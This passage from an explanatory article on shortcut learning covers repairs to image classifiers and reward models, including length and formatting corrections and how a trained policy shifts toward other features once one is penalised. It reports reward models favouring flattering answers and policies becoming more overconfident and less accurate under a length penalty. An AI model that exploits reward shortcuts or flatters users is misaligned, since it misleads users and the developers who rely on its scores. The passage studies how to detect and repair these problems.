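The repairs made less difference when the confounding was moderate. On a toy task with handwritten digits, the repairs didn't help substantially until more than 85% of the images followed the pattern. Müller and Berens also repaired only one known shortcut at a time, so their results don't show whether the networks started using a different one.

Rebalancing is easy to apply to a reward model. If the longer answer is better in 700 training pairs and the shorter one in 300, the developer can give each of the 300 a weight of 7/3.

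### When the confounder and the label always coincide

Rebalancing repeats the training cases that break the link between sex and diagnosis, so it works only if some exist. If every patient with fluid is a man and every patient without it is a woman, there are no such cases to repeat. Disentanglement fails too, because sex and diagnosis are then the same variable in the training data, and making the disease part of the representation independent of sex also makes it independent of diagnosis.

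A rule that detects fluid and a rule that detects men give the same answer on every training image, so a better algorithm can't solve the problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a general result from earlier work that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable elsewhere. Adding data from more hospitals helps only if the hospitals differ enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that even when the data identify the reliable feature, finding it may take too much computation.

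A general penalty on the model's weights can make the model rely more on a shortcut. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) simulated a shortcut that carried about as much information as two genuine features unknown to the developers. A penalty that favors using few features put all the weight on the shortcut.

The remedy is to add cases that don't follow the pattern. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) did this with a "specialist teacher", a network trained on a small, clean part of the data. In the rest of the data, they added a small square to every X-ray with a collapsed lung and to no others, then trained a second network, the student, on these images. The student had to predict the labels and also match the teacher's probabilities at several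 of its layers.

Without the teacher, the student detected every collapsed lung with a square and none without one, a gap of 1.00 in the detection rate. The teacher reduced the gap to 0.08, compared with 0.02 for a network trained entirely on clean images. On X-rays from another institution, the student's AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Matching only the teacher's final output left a gap of 0.66. When the planted shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, the gap was still 0.38 with the teacher.

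The teacher was trained on 20% of the data, but on skin images, training it on only 5%, or 56 images, still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. The small set has to be free of the shortcut, though. When 5% of the teacher's collapsed-lung images contained the noise or a square in a fixed position, the student did noticeably worse. Most of these shortcuts were artificial, so real ones may be harder to keep out. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a small set of expert-graded pairs in which length, source and format don't predict the preferred answer.

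### Length and format corrections in reward models

Developers can also correct a trained reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to maths questions. They averaged the model's final internal numbers h for each kind and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score:

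h′ = h − α(p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), full removal (α = 1) gives (3, 0), and half removal gives (3, 2).

The oldest model favored long answers, and the correction cut the correlation between its scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07. But several of the newer models penalized long answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length and had apparently gone too far. The same correction reduced both biases.

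Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, using a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the size of the drop is more informative than whether it falls within the margin.

The method did not work on flattery. The models often favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, and the correction couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses.

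When Sun and colleagues switched off ten formatting features, accuracy rose on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where formatting favors the wrong answer. But it fell by an average of 5.1 points on the Easy pairs, where some loss is expected because formatting had been helping. On the Normal pairs, it fell by about 1 point.

They also tried a cruder correction, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal numbers. The table compares the corrections on two reward models.

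| Model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, none | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
| Skywork, ten features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Skywork, average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | 52.1% |
| Tulu, none | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Tulu, its own ten features off | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| Tulu, Skywork's ten features off | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |

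Anyone who tested only on the Hard pairs would choose the subtraction, even though it reversed Skywork's preference and left it barely better than guessing when the styles matched. Reusing Skywork's features on Tulu also looks excellent on the Hard pairs, but it lowered Tulu's score on the Normal pairs by 10 points. Tulu may have been using some of those features to judge clarity.

### How one bias replaces another

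Imaging researchers have seen networks start using a second shortcut after the first was removed. *Peel, Don't Whack* calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent when a policy is trained against a repaired reward model.

Standard training favors an answer in proportion to its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), where β limits how far the policy can move. Suppose the score adds a weight g for each feature, and the features vary in the policy's answers along normal curves. Then the average of feature j moves by

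shift in j = (1/β) × sum over features k of cov(j, k) × g(k)

where cov(j, k) is the covariance, which is negative if answers with more of one feature tend to have less of the other.

Suppose two features, length and confidence, each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and β is 1. Hedging takes words, so confident answers tend to be shorter, and the covariance is −0.5. Training then raises each feature by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a repair sets the weight on length to zero, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. Confidence now rises twice as much, although its weight hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been limiting its increase. An auditor should therefore look especially closely at features that tend to be low when the repaired one is high.

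Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model with a length penalty:

new score = old score − λ × tokens/100

With λ at 8, a hedging sentence of 20 tokens costs 1.6 points.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

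Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less certain that the penalty lowered trivia accuracy through overconfidence. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the shorter answers may have left out useful working. The repair would have looked successful if only answer length had been checked.

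A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, flattery did not change significantly.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The formula suggests that this is because the result depends on how features vary together in the policy's own answers, which a fixed test set may not reveal. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve of the studies found that the policy improved but didn't report what happened to other features.

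A simpler problem is that a correlation across all the answers in a fixed test set can hide a length bias among answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction that had cut the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. When they compared answers to the same question, all four newer reward models penalised longer answers after the correction, and in three of them the link between score and length was stronger than before.

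Repairing several features together doesn't remove the problem. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained a reward model whose scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Its accuracy on RM-Bench still fell from 90.6% on Easy pairs to 46.9% on Hard ones, so it was relying on some aspect of style, possibly formatting.

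### When a feature should stay

A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each warning sign an answer names, and a repair subtracts one point per 100 words.

| Answer | Before repair | One point per 100 words | Half a point per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs in 100 words | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Five signs in 200 words | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
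| Three signs in 200 words | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The stronger penalty correctly marks down the padded answer but no longer distinguishes the complete answer from the short one. The weaker penalty puts all three answers in the right order. A repair therefore needs testing at several strengths.

A repair should aim to make length irrelevant to the score when the content is equally good. Fein and colleagues adopt a version of this target that holds correctness fixed. To meet it, the overall correlation between score and length may need to rise. Their repair raised that correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 in one Skywork model that had penalised long correct answers, a result that an auditor expecting zero would have judged a failure.

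Confidence is similar, since a correct answer should sound surer than a wrong one. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Half removal left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

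Some features listed as shortcuts don't belong there, such as helpfulness as rated by GPT-4o, which Ye and colleagues included. Before recommending a repair, the auditor should ask experts whether they would still want the feature rewarded if the answers were otherwise equal.

### Tests for a repaired evaluator

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that researchers usually test a repair only on data without the known shortcut. This test can't show whether the model now uses relevant features or another shortcut. A repaired evaluator should pass three kinds of test on cases that weren't used in the repair.

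1. **The original failure.** The auditor repeats the edited pairs and the balanced test that exposed the shortcut, and reports both halves of the balanced test. If a repair reversed the 95% and 45% of the earlier balancing example, the balanced accuracy would still be 70%, but the evaluator would now favor short answers just as strongly.

2. **Features the repair did not target.** The auditor runs edited pairs for every other suspect on the list, then checks what the evaluator selects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run or best-of-N selection, which generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. They advise using at least two different starting models and recording length, confidence, flattery and correctness before and after the repair. Best-of-N needs only scores, so it also works on a commercial judge.

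3. **Cases where the feature is legitimate.** For length, these are pairs in which experts prefer the longer answer because it contains a needed warning or step. For confidence, they are correct answers with and without needless hedging, and for flattery, conversations in which the user is right. The repaired evaluator should do about as well on these as the original did.

The auditor should also compare the spread of the scores before and after the repair. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

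An evaluator that passes the first and third tests but fails the second may still be useful for ranking finished answers if experts check the features that shifted, but the developer shouldn't use it to train a policy. If an evaluator fails the third test, a weaker correction is worth trying first. If no correction strength passes both the first and third tests, the developer should restrict the evaluator to comparisons where both answers are equal on the shortcut feature, or withdraw it if users can't follow that restriction.
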